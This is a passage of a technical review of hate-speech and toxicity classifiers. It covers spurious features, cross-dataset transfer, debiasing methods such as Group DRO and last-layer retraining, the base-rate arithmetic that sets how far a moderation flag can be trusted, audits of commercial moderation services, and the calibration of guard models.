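| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.3 | 75.8 | 55.5 |

All four detectors did better on the machine-written text than on MHS, so machine authorship alone doesn't make hate speech hard to detect. Scores on the two human-written sets also differ by up to 22 points. The gap for Llama Guard 3 is too large to be explained by the share of hateful texts in each set. That share is about 46% in *HateBench* and 24% in the MHS test set that Paschalides and colleagues used. If it were 24% in *HateBench* too, Llama Guard 3's F1 score there would fall only to about 80.

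Machine-written data can also introduce new spurious features. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* generated a new version of the dataset. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced 1,330 harmless texts and no hateful ones, while more than two thirds of Mistral's usable texts were hateful. A classifier trained on this data could do fairly well by recognising which model had written a text.

### Different definitions or spurious features?

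One objection to cross-dataset tests is that a classifier may fail on a new dataset because it correctly applies the old dataset's rule. Datasets do have different rules for what counts as hate speech. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, tabulates the annotation guidelines of the most studied datasets by the acts and targets they cover. Attacks on people solely for being men, white or heterosexual do not count in Dynamic, a set of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, while MHS counts hostility based on any innate characteristic. A perfect classifier for one would therefore make mistakes on the other.

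Paschalides and colleagues say they can't attribute their small classifiers' poor scores outside the training dataset to the definition alone, because the texts, annotators and definitions all changed together. They therefore also tested the effect of changing only the definition. Seven models that accept written instructions judged the same texts with and without the dataset's own definition, giving 28 comparisons across four datasets. If definitions were the main problem, supplying the right one should have helped. It significantly improved agreement with the labels in 8 comparisons, reduced it in 8 and made no clear difference in 12.

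The definition did change many individual verdicts, up to 28% for one model and dataset. With Qwen3.5-4B on Dynamic, it changed 21% of verdicts, with 7% becoming correct and 14% becoming wrong. These results could mean that the models follow definitions badly, or that the annotators did. The researchers also had to use a substitute definition for HateXplain because they could not confirm the original. *DefVerify* (2024) found a similar mismatch in trained classifiers. For most of the six datasets it examined, the classifiers failed to recognise some aspects of hate speech that the dataset's own definition explicitly mentions.

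On HateXplain, a simple classifier that uses only word and character counts scored 0.639 at sorting posts into hateful, offensive and normal, while GPT-6 Sol scored 0.604 with the definition in its prompt. The simple classifier's advantage can't come from a better understanding of the definition, so it must come from patterns in the dataset's wording and labels. Those patterns may reflect an unwritten standard that the annotators shared or accidents of how the posts were collected, and the two explanations are difficult to separate.

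Relabelling the new posts under the old rule would separate changes in the texts from changes in the rule. Let $A(T, R)$ be a classifier's accuracy on texts from dataset $T$ with labels that follow rule $R$. For a classifier trained on dataset 1, the loss on dataset 2 splits into two parts:

$$A(1,1) - A(2,2) = \underbrace{\big[A(1,1) - A(2,1)\big]}_{\text{new texts}} + \underbrace{\big[A(2,1) - A(2,2)\big]}_{\text{new rule}}.$$

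Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 90% on the old dataset and 65% on the new one. Reviewers relabel the new posts under the old rule, and accuracy on those labels is 78%. The new texts then account for 12 of the 25 lost points and the new rule for 13. The reviewers should also relabel some old posts without knowing which posts are old. If they often disagree with the original labels, the written policy doesn't capture the standard the first annotators applied.

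Even the 12 points may reflect harder posts as well as misleading cues. Training a classifier on both sets of texts, like the *ParsHate* model trained on all years, helps estimate how hard the new posts are. Removing a suspected cue from the new posts, as in *UNMASK*, shows whether that cue causes the errors. Paschalides and colleagues recommend labelling the same texts under several definitions, with a separate label for each criterion, but have not done so.

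The existing evidence supports both explanations. *xList-Hate* (2026), which replaces the single hate speech verdict with a checklist of narrower questions, attributes poor transfer to inconsistent definitions and to shortcuts specific to each dataset. Definitions make it hard to explain why Wiegand and colleagues' classifier flagged most tweets about sport, which no reasonable rule would forbid, or why BERT's performance fell on HatEval's official test set, where the definition was the same. Poor transfer to Davidson is much weaker evidence of spurious features, because that dataset contains many tweets that are merely offensive.

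### Whether large language models escape the problem

A prompted language model that has never trained on a dataset's labels can't have learned cues that exist only in those labels. This probably explains why LLaMA-3 lost so little on the official HatEval tweets. But LLaMA-3 might instead have seen the public datasets during pretraining, the initial training on large collections of text. Shubeli and colleagues checked this possibility with OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data are public. Between 34% and 60% of the test posts in the three datasets appeared there in whole or in part. They then took ToxiGen, the set of machine-written statements about minority groups, and removed every text that matched the pretraining data. OLMo-7B still had an AUC of 0.870, compared with an average of 0.632 for BERT models trained on the other datasets, so memorised test posts can't explain its whole advantage.

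Size and training matter, however. An OLMo model with about 1 billion parameters scored 0.357 on the same texts, worse than guessing. Fine-tuning a large model on a fixed list of harms can also make it depend on particular data, as Llama Guard 3's low score on MHS suggests. GPT-6 Sol, which was nearly perfect on HateCheck, scored only 0.682 on MHS, even with that dataset's definition in its prompt.

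Language models may also carry correlations from their pretraining. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* used GPT-5-mini to label text and compared its labels with human ones. The model's F1 score was 0.959 on texts about Christians but 0.754 on texts about Asian people and 0.761 on texts about Black people. It labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Some groups' texts may be harder to judge, so the gaps in F1 don't prove that the group names caused the errors.

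Testing such a model on a new dataset may not show whether it relies on identity terms. As Bell and Wang noted, the association between a group and hostility may hold in the new data too, and the model's score would then stay steady. Paired sentences like HateCheck's can still reveal the problem, because they don't require a dataset where the association fails.

A small classifier trained on a language model's labels can learn the model's errors. Researchers retrained BERT on LLaMA-3's confident labels for HateXplain posts, 35.2% of which disagreed with the human labels. In 99% of those disagreements, LLaMA-3 labeled a post hateful when the human label was not hateful. Some of LLaMA-3's labels may still be reasonable, since the researchers counted a post as not hateful when its three annotators gave three different answers.

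## Training classifiers to rely less on spurious features

Developers can make a classifier rely less on spurious features by changing the training examples, the weight given to each example, or how the trained network uses what it has learned. Nearly all of these methods require a person or tool to identify the spurious feature first.

### Adding counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is an edited copy of a training comment. If the edit removes only the violation, the correct label changes while the topic, names and style stay the same. To label both versions correctly, a classifier must use the words that changed.

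In *Disarming Strategic Text*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues (2025) automated this for moderation. Several language models mark the words that cause a violation, and the method keeps the passages on which they agree. It then rewrites those words to comply with the policy, judges each rewritten text again, and discards those whose label did not change. The remaining texts are harmless but closely resemble violations.

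On datasets of advertisements and toxic comments, adding these examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 6.3 points. This measure averages a classifier's precision over all levels of recall. The best ratio of added to original examples differed between tasks.

The earlier worked example suggests why adding more rewrites does not always help. In that example, 60% of the 1,000 comments naming a religion were toxic, compared with 10% of the other 9,000. Adding one harmless rewrite of each toxic comment lowers those shares to 37.5% and 9.1%, so naming a religion still predicts toxicity. Adding five rewrites of each lowers them to 15% and 6.7%, but rewrites then make up 43% of the training data. Because all the rewrites are harmless, the classifier could learn to treat their style as a sign of harmlessness.

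*UNMASK* left its own edited comments out of training because edited text can introduce new artefacts and, according to evidence it cites, the benefit of training on such text depends on the kind of edit.

### Giving more weight to the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss on whichever group is doing worst. The developer first divides the training data by label and spurious feature, so that harmless comments mentioning Islam form one group, for example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, then look for the parameters $\theta$ that achieve

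$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell\big(p_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$.

The earlier table of 1,000 comments shows how this differs from standard training. The classifier wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 harmless comments that mention Islam and 20 of the 850 other harmless comments. Suppose a change to the classifier would reduce the first number to 10 and increase the second to 40. Total errors would rise from 60 to 70, so the change would be worse under standard training, which minimises the average error. But it would be better under training that minimises the worst group's error, because the highest error rate in any group would fall from 40% to 22.5%. In practice, both kinds of training use losses instead of error counts.

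Group DRO fails when a large network fits its training data almost perfectly, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues found this with BERT on MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. After long training, accuracy on the worst group of test examples was 65.7% with standard training and 66.4% with Group DRO. When they stopped training early, the figures were 66.0% and 77.7%, and average accuracy was only 1.4 points lower with Group DRO than with standard training.

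A strong penalty on large weights can also prevent this overfitting, but it helps only when combined with Group DRO. On Waterbirds, a dataset of artificial bird images, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6% with Group DRO but lowered it from 60.0% to 21.3% with standard training. The drop under standard training fits Bombari and Mondelli's proof that regularisation can push a model towards spurious features.

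### Training twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a classifier's own mistakes instead. They train a first classifier briefly and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. They then train a second classifier that counts each of those examples $\lambda$ times:

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell\big(p_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell\big(p_\theta(x),y\big).$$

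In the table of 1,000 comments, 29% of the comments that mention Islam are toxic, compared with 9% of the others. If each of the 60 comments the classifier got wrong counts five times, those shares become 18% and 14%. A mention of Islam then predicts toxicity much less well, even though no one specified that feature in advance.

Across four datasets, including CivilComments, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points, which closed 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO. It lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

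### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a spurious feature may have learned the core features too. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this on Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A model with standard training classified 73.8% of the worst group correctly with the original images, and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. For a model trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

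The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation and turns it into a score. If the core features are already in the representation, new weights may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Train the whole network on all the training data in the standard way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest of the network.
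3. Build a balanced set from held-out examples by keeping everything in the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each other group.
4. Compute the representation $r(x)$ of each example in the balanced set and fit a new last layer, $p = \sigma(w^{\mathsf T} r(x) + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A penalty on the weights $w$ encourages the layer to ignore unhelpful features.
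5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

A balanced set drawn from the 1,000 comments in the table would contain only 80, with 20 from each group. Half of the comments that mention Islam and half of those that don't would be toxic, so a mention would not help predict toxicity. Eighty comments are too few to train a whole network, but training only the last layer takes less data because it has far fewer weights.

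Kirichenko and colleagues report these results for BERT on CivilComments.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nowhere | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, for tuning and retraining | 70.1% | 87.2% |

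The three methods perform almost equally well on the worst group. Just Train Twice loses the least average accuracy, while last-layer retraining takes far less compute than the other two.

### Discounting or erasing a shortcut

Product of experts trains the main classifier alongside a small model that sees only whether each suspected pattern is present. During training, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. The odds therefore multiply:

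$$\frac{p(\text{toxic})}{p(\text{harmless})}=\frac{p_{\text{main}}(\text{toxic})}{p_{\text{main}}(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{p_{\text{pattern}}(\text{toxic})}{p_{\text{pattern}}(\text{harmless})}.$$

In the worked example, the small model learns to give comments a probability of 0.60 if they name the religion and 0.10 if they don't. The name adds no further information for the main classifier, which therefore has to learn from other evidence. The developer then uses the main classifier alone.

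Another option is to edit the representation. The method in *LEACE* (2023) removes a feature, such as whether a comment names a religion, so that no linear classifier can predict it from the representation with a lower loss than a constant guess. Fitting the edit requires labels for the feature, but applying it to new comments does not. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE makes the smallest such change on average and removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no feature.

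Erasing a spurious feature can damage a core feature that correlates with it. Suppose the representation in the worked example contains just two numbers. The first is 1 for toxic comments and 0 for harmless ones, and the second records whether the comment names the religion. LEACE makes the second number constant and shifts the first until its average is the same for comments that name the religion and comments that don't.

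| Comment | Toxicity number before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, names the religion | 1 | 0.55 |
| Toxic, no name | 1 | 1.05 |
| Harmless, names the religion | 0 | −0.45 |
| Harmless, no name | 0 | 0.05 |

Global erasure moves toxic comments that name the religion closer to harmless comments that don't. In a real network, where the toxicity signal is noisy, a classifier could then miss more of these toxic comments. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts global erasure with erasure within each label, which in this example would compare toxic comments only with other toxic comments and so leave the toxicity number unchanged.

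### The comparison on CivilComments

*UNMASK* compared these repairs using the patterns that GPT-4o had found, so nobody had to label the groups by hand. For last-layer retraining, each pattern divides the training comments into four groups by whether the pattern is present and whether the comment is toxic. The method samples equally from the four groups, then pools the samples from all the patterns (nine for BERT and ten for RoBERTa).

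The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows results for the same methods on MNLI, where the groups depend on the label and on whether the second sentence contains a negation. The SCER method penalises certain directions in the representation during training and also targets the worst group's error.

| Method | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa | MNLI, BERT |
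|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.0% | 55.7% | 62.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.8% | 72.1% | 37.9% |
| Retraining the whole network on balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% | 68.6% |
| SCER | 67.1% | 67.6% | 73.9% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% | 71.3% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% | 35.2% |
| Product of experts with extra group weighting | 64.7% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

Last-layer retraining performed best on CivilComments for both models. For BERT, it lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Its worst-group accuracy was 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with hand-labelled groups. Automatically found patterns can therefore replace identity labels for retraining, but measuring worst-group accuracy still requires those labels.

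The gain may not come entirely from weaker reliance on identity terms. Only about 8% of CivilComments are toxic, compared with half of a balanced set, so retraining on a balanced set also makes a classifier more likely to flag comments. That alone would improve results on standard BERT's worst group, which is toxic comments that mention Christians. Lowering standard BERT's threshold for flagging comments would be a useful control.

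A more direct check is to remove the patterns from comments again after the repair and measure how much the prediction changes. For BERT, the average change was 62% smaller than before the repair with last-layer retraining and 52% smaller with product of experts, so both methods reduced reliance on the patterns but did not eliminate it.

One of the patterns consists of derogatory terms such as "idiot", which are arguably a core feature. Balancing the groups for that pattern teaches the classifier not to treat "idiot" as evidence of toxicity. Worst-group accuracy covers only comments that mention an identity, so it would not show whether the resulting classifier misses ordinary insults more often.

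### Why the ranking changes between tasks

Last-layer retraining was the best repair on CivilComments but did much worse than standard training on MNLI. The MNLI result comes from a group of only 87 sentence pairs, and the groups overlap with the patterns the repairs target. *UNMASK* therefore puts more weight on HANS, a test set designed to mislead models that judge sentence pairs by their shared words. Standard BERT scored 52.4% on HANS, and last-layer retraining did no better. Product of experts scored 63.8%, and the version with extra weighting scored 65.0%.

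*UNMASK* suggests that the difference comes from how the shortcuts relate to the labels. In CivilComments, identity terms mostly predict one label, toxic, and the frozen network already separates toxic comments from harmless ones well. In MNLI, the shortcuts involve all three labels and depend on comparing two sentences, so new weights in the last layer may not be enough to correct for them.

Which starting model performs better also depends on the dataset. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS with standard training, far above BERT, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 3.3 points lower than BERT's. Better pretraining evidently reduced reliance on word overlap but did not weaken the link between identity terms and toxicity.

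LEACE can be especially harmful when the classifier wasn't relying on the erased features. On film reviews, BERT did not use the sentiment words that *UNMASK* tested as shortcuts. Erasing the directions for those words still cut its accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%, while last-layer retraining with the same words left it at 91.9%. Erasing a word's direction can also remove information shared with other signs of the reviewer's opinion.

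### Fewer false flags and more missed abuse

Training a classifier to rely less on spurious features can also change which mistakes it makes. *UNMASK* trained BERT with product of experts several times, using its own patterns and three simpler sets of features. One of the simpler sets was the list of ten insults found by the search for single words.

With *UNMASK*'s patterns, the classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each of the eight identities than the three alternatives did on average. Its accuracy on these comments was 0.1 to 6.1 points higher, with the largest gains on comments that mention Black or LGBTQ people. But it also missed more toxic comments about each identity, with accuracy 0.9 to 5.9 points lower. *UNMASK* attributes this to stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity.

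This comparison is between versions of product of experts, so it doesn't show that the repair misses more abuse than standard training. In at least one group it missed less: product of experts with *UNMASK*'s patterns caught 67% of the toxic comments that mention Christians, while standard BERT caught about 59%. Average accuracy over all 16 groups was 77.7% before the repair and 77.6% after it, so the repair mostly spread errors more evenly.

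Worst-group accuracy treats false flags and missed violations as equally bad. A platform that deletes flagged comments automatically may care more about false flags, while one that sends them to moderators may care more about missed violations. Platforms should therefore examine the two error rates separately before choosing a training method.

### Ten questions and a decision tree

*xList-Hate* (February 2026) limits the information that reaches the final classifier. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises people or calls for violence. Another question is whether the writer endorses the hateful message or is quoting or joking. The model answers each question separately, using a short explanation and a few examples, and is not asked whether the post is hate speech.

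A decision tree then uses the ten answers to classify the post. It learns from labelled posts which combinations of answers count as hateful in a particular dataset. The tree might check the answers on slurs, endorsement and threats before it reaches a verdict, and a moderator can read that path. It can't learn that football or a certain hashtag predicts hate, because its only inputs are the ten answers.

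The study compared this checklist with standard fine-tuning on three datasets: MHS, HateXplain and Stormfront, a collection of posts from a white supremacist forum. The table gives the AUC on the dataset used for training, then the average AUC on four other datasets. Both Gemma columns use Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters.

| Training dataset | Gemma with checklist (same / other) | Gemma, fine-tuned (same / other) | BERT, fine-tuned (same / other) |
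|---|---|---|---|
| MHS | 0.846 / 0.870 | 0.913 / 0.889 | 0.869 / 0.742 |
| HateXplain | 0.837 / 0.883 | 0.915 / 0.864 | 0.866 / 0.688 |
| Stormfront | 0.900 / 0.846 | 0.950 / 0.862 | 0.845 / 0.665 |

Fine-tuning Gemma gave better results than the checklist on the training dataset in all three cases and on other datasets in two. The full study has 24 such comparisons, covering eight language models and three training datasets. On the training dataset, fine-tuning did better in 23 comparisons and tied in one. On other datasets, it did better in 16 and the checklist did better in eight.

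*xList-Hate* emphasises a different measure, the AUC on another dataset as a percentage of the AUC on the training dataset. The checklist usually does better by this measure, partly because its AUC on the training dataset is lower. For example, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MHS, the checklist averaged 110% and fine-tuning averaged 99.5%, but the fine-tuned model had a higher AUC on the other datasets (0.887 against 0.816).

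The checklist protects against some severe failures. When the researchers fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on HateXplain, its AUC was 0.924 on that dataset but averaged 0.658 on the others. With the checklist, the same model scored 0.830 on HateXplain and averaged 0.901 on the others. In 37 of 40 comparisons, the checklist also beat asking the models directly whether a post was hate speech, although it had the advantage of a decision tree trained on labelled posts.

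Spurious features can still affect the ten answers. In one case, the Mistral model answered that a post contained a racial slur and dehumanised people, and the tree labelled the post hateful. The post used a form of the slur that some Black speakers use in a friendly way, and the annotators had labelled the post not hateful. The researchers consider the annotators' label a mistake, but the model may instead have misread African American English.

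The checklist is also slow, since every post requires ten calls to a language model. On a single graphics processor, the ten calls took 0.2 to 2.7 seconds per post, depending on the model. If the ten questions still cover the rule, a new dataset or policy may need only a new tree, which takes almost no time to train.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Developers can use Just Train Twice to train a classifier without identifying the spurious feature, but they need to identify it to tune the method. Liu and colleagues found group labels on a validation set essential for choosing settings such as $\lambda$ and the length of the first round of training. Without these labels, a developer would probably choose the settings with the best average accuracy, which may restore the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods for reducing this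 reliance need group labels for tuning, and argue that a developer who has them should also use them for training.

The method also depends on the first classifier making informative mistakes. *UNMASK* left the method out of the CivilComments comparison because BERT got only about 3% of the examples wrong, too few for the second round of training to work. Some of those mistakes may be labelling errors, which the method would give extra weight.

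Automatic topic sorting can supply training groups without anyone having to identify a spurious feature first. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbot responses labelled by three people and three language models. Software sorted the responses into 15 topics by the words they contained, and the researchers treated each combination of topic and label as a group. Their method learns how much weight to give each annotator on each response, and adjusts those weights using Group DRO on a small set with verified labels.

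They also tried a version without groups, which minimises the loss on whichever examples currently have the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy was 77.8% with topic groups and 68.3% without them, while average accuracy was 89.8% with them and 86.7% without. The same topics defined the groups in training and testing, which favours the version trained with them. Still, topics are among the shortcuts that *UNMASK* can't find.

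A fix aimed at one spurious feature may also help with another. When *UNMASK* balanced the groups using only the list of ten insults, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.8%, even though the list contained no identity terms. But the results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and some of the gain may again come from training on more toxic comments.

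Any of these methods can leave a classifier relying on a spurious feature that is correlated with the label in every chosen group. For example, if comments in a certain dialect are more likely to be labeled toxic in every topic, balancing the topics doesn't remove that correlation. If the annotators misjudged comments in that dialect, even balancing by dialect would leave their wrong labels in the training data.

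## What a flag is evidence for

Existing fixes reduce a classifier's reliance on spurious features but do not eliminate it, so a platform still has to decide how much to trust each flag. The right level of trust depends on the classifier's error rates and on how common violations are, and it can differ sharply between two posts with the same score.

### From error rates to a probability

Let $V$ mean that a post breaks the rule and $F$ that the classifier flags it. Three numbers determine how often a flag is right: the prevalence of violations $\pi = P(V)$, the recall $r = P(F \mid V)$, and the false positive rate $f = P(F \mid \text{not } V)$. Violations that the classifier catches make up a share $\pi r$ of all posts, and harmless posts that it wrongly flags make up $(1-\pi)f$. The probability that a flagged post breaks the rule is therefore

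$$P(V \mid F) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With a prevalence of 1%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the probability that a flagged post is a violation is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or 31%. Among 10,000 posts, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 violations and 198 of the 9,900 harmless posts. More than two thirds of its flags are wrong, although it classifies 98% of harmless posts correctly.

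The same result in terms of odds separates the evidence in the flag from what the platform knew beforehand:

$$\frac{P(V \mid F)}{P(\text{not } V \mid F)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}.$$

The factor $r/f$ is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 45, so a flag raises the odds of a violation from 1:99 to 45:99. At this prevalence, half of all flags would be correct if the ratio were 99, which at 90% recall requires a false positive rate of 0.9%. Nine in ten would be correct if the false positive rate were 0.1%.

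Now suppose that some posts contain a spurious cue, such as the name of a religion, and that the cue raises the false positive rate to 10%. The likelihood ratio for these posts is only 9, and the probability that a flagged one breaks the rule is 8%. In the extreme case, the classifier flags every post with the cue, so $r$ and $f$ are both 1 among those posts. The ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 1% because the flag is evidence only that the post contains the cue.

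Hate speech can be much rarer than 1%. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and had three native speakers label each one. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. At that prevalence, 12% of the same classifier's flags would be correct, and only 3% of its flags on posts with the cue.

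### Why false flags cluster around the cue

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 posts carry the cue and that 1% of posts break the rule with or without it.

| Posts | Total | Violations flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 1,000 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Without the cue | 9,000 | 81 | 178 | 31% |
| All | 10,000 | 90 | 277 | 25% |

Posts with the cue are 10% of all posts but 36% of the false flags (99 of 277). In general, if a share $q$ of harmless posts carry the cue and the cue multiplies the false positive rate by $k$, those posts account for a share

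$$\frac{qk}{qk + 1 - q}$$

of the false flags. On a forum where half of the harmless posts name the religion, a fivefold increase would put the name in 83% of them.

A moderator who reads only flagged posts would see the cue in 29% of them and could easily conclude that posts with the cue are more likely to break the rule. A platform that trains its next classifier on unchecked flags has the same problem. Its training data would label 10.8% of posts with the cue as violations, compared with 2.9% of other posts, although the true rate is 1% for both groups. The new classifier would therefore learn a correlation that the old one created.

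Similar clustering appears in real systems, though it is harder to measure than in an invented example. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the chat filter of the livestreaming site Twitch. Most of AutoMod's false positives came from DynaHate, a set of texts people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers, and nearly 73% of the false positives from DynaHate contained profanity. The audit attributes this to overreliance on swearing. But DynaHate contains a lot of swearing, so the 73% figure supports that explanation only if profanity is clearly less common among the harmless texts that AutoMod did not flag.

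Tonneau and colleagues examined the tweets that the best classifier for each language scored as most hateful. Among the top 0.5%, an average of 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group, making offensive language the largest source of false positives. Other errors came from tweets that quoted or mentioned hate. Curated test sets understate the problem because they contain fewer such tweets than ordinary use does.

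### An audit of five commercial services

Few platforms publish the error rates used in the formula, but outsiders can measure them for services that anyone can query. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services with over five million queries between March and August 2024. The table gives its results for 50,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic. The last two columns are calculated from those error rates using the formula above.

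| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed | Precision if 50% are toxic | Precision if 1% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 96% | 19% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 92% | 11% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 81% | 4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 78% | 3% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 63% | 2% |

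In a forum where 1% of comments are toxic, about four in five of Perspective's flags would be wrong, although results on balanced data alone would suggest that nearly all are right. The real figures could be worse, since the researchers kept only comments on which all annotators agreed. Perspective also had an advantage here because Jigsaw both ran the service and published Civil Comments.

Error rates varied widely between datasets. On HateXplain, every service flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts. On ToxiGen, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. This is partly due to the choice of threshold. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83 even though its accuracy was only 61.6%, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements.

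Differences between groups were larger still. ToxiGen contained 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. At least 185 of the flagged statements must have been harmless, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1.08. If 1% of posts about Jewish people broke the rule, a flag from this service would raise the probability that a post broke it to no more than 1.1%. Hartmann and colleagues report false positive rates of up to 99% for Google's service on statements about Jewish or disabled people.

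The full comparison of groups uses a version of AUC in which half of the texts are about the group and half come from the whole dataset. Guessing would score 0.50. On ToxiGen, Google's service scored 0.76 for women, 0.57 for LGBTQIA+ people, 0.50 for Muslims, 0.49 for Jewish people and 0.41 for disabled people. OpenAI's service scored between 0.82 and 0.93 for every group.

The researchers also swapped identity terms in otherwise identical sentences to check whether the terms themselves affect the scores. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service, and "gay" had an especially large effect, averaging 0.24. Terms for Latino people usually lowered it. Google's service did poorly on texts about Muslims, but swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" changed its scores less than would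 be expected from those results, so other words in the texts may be responsible.

The researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives and 6% of Perspective's. The researchers judged 13% of Perspective's false positives to be hateful after all, so some of the measured errors are mistakes in the labels.

### What calibration means

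Many classifiers return a score that looks like a probability, and it is tempting to read the evidence straight from it. That works only if the classifier is calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, use the standard definition, in which a model with verdict $\hat y$ and confidence $\hat p$ is perfectly calibrated if

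$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p.$$

Among verdicts given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To measure departures from this, researchers sort $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct verdicts in bin $m$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Suppose a classifier gives half of its verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80% of those right, and gives the other half with 70% confidence and gets 70% right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = 7.5 percentage points.

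Calibration, like accuracy, is measured as an average over posts, so a classifier can have a low ECE even when a spurious cue makes its scores wrong for some kinds of post. In the table of 10,000 posts, 25% of flags were correct. A classifier that gave every flagged post a 25% probability of breaking the rule would be perfectly calibrated on the flagged posts as a whole, but the true probability would be 8% for those with the cue and 31% for the rest.

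*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found a large difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between harmful and harmless items. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo 2 had the lowest overall ECE of the five models Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of the harmful items.

### How guard models' confidence holds up

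Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on public benchmarks of requests to chatbots and chatbots' answers. A guard model gives its verdict by generating a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", so they calculated its confidence by rescaling the probabilities of those words to add up to 1. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 11.4%. Most models were overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence.

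Calibration error varied widely between the datasets behind these averages. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of requests and 33.8% on another. On requests that people had disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards, it had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence could account for at most 13 points of that ECE, because an F1 score of 92.8% means that at least 87% of the verdicts were right. By the paper's definitions, WildGuard must therefore have been underconfident on many of these requests. Because its confidence could be too high or too low, a platform could not fix it by lowering every score.

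Newer models are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) averaged ECE over seven benchmarks held out from training. Llama Guard 4 scored 12.7%, worse than Llama Guard 3 at 9.5%, and the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 13.8%. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, scored best at 8.8%. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained a second model to estimate whether a guard model's verdict is correct. On 13 datasets the second model had not seen, the best combination had an ECE of 20.6%.

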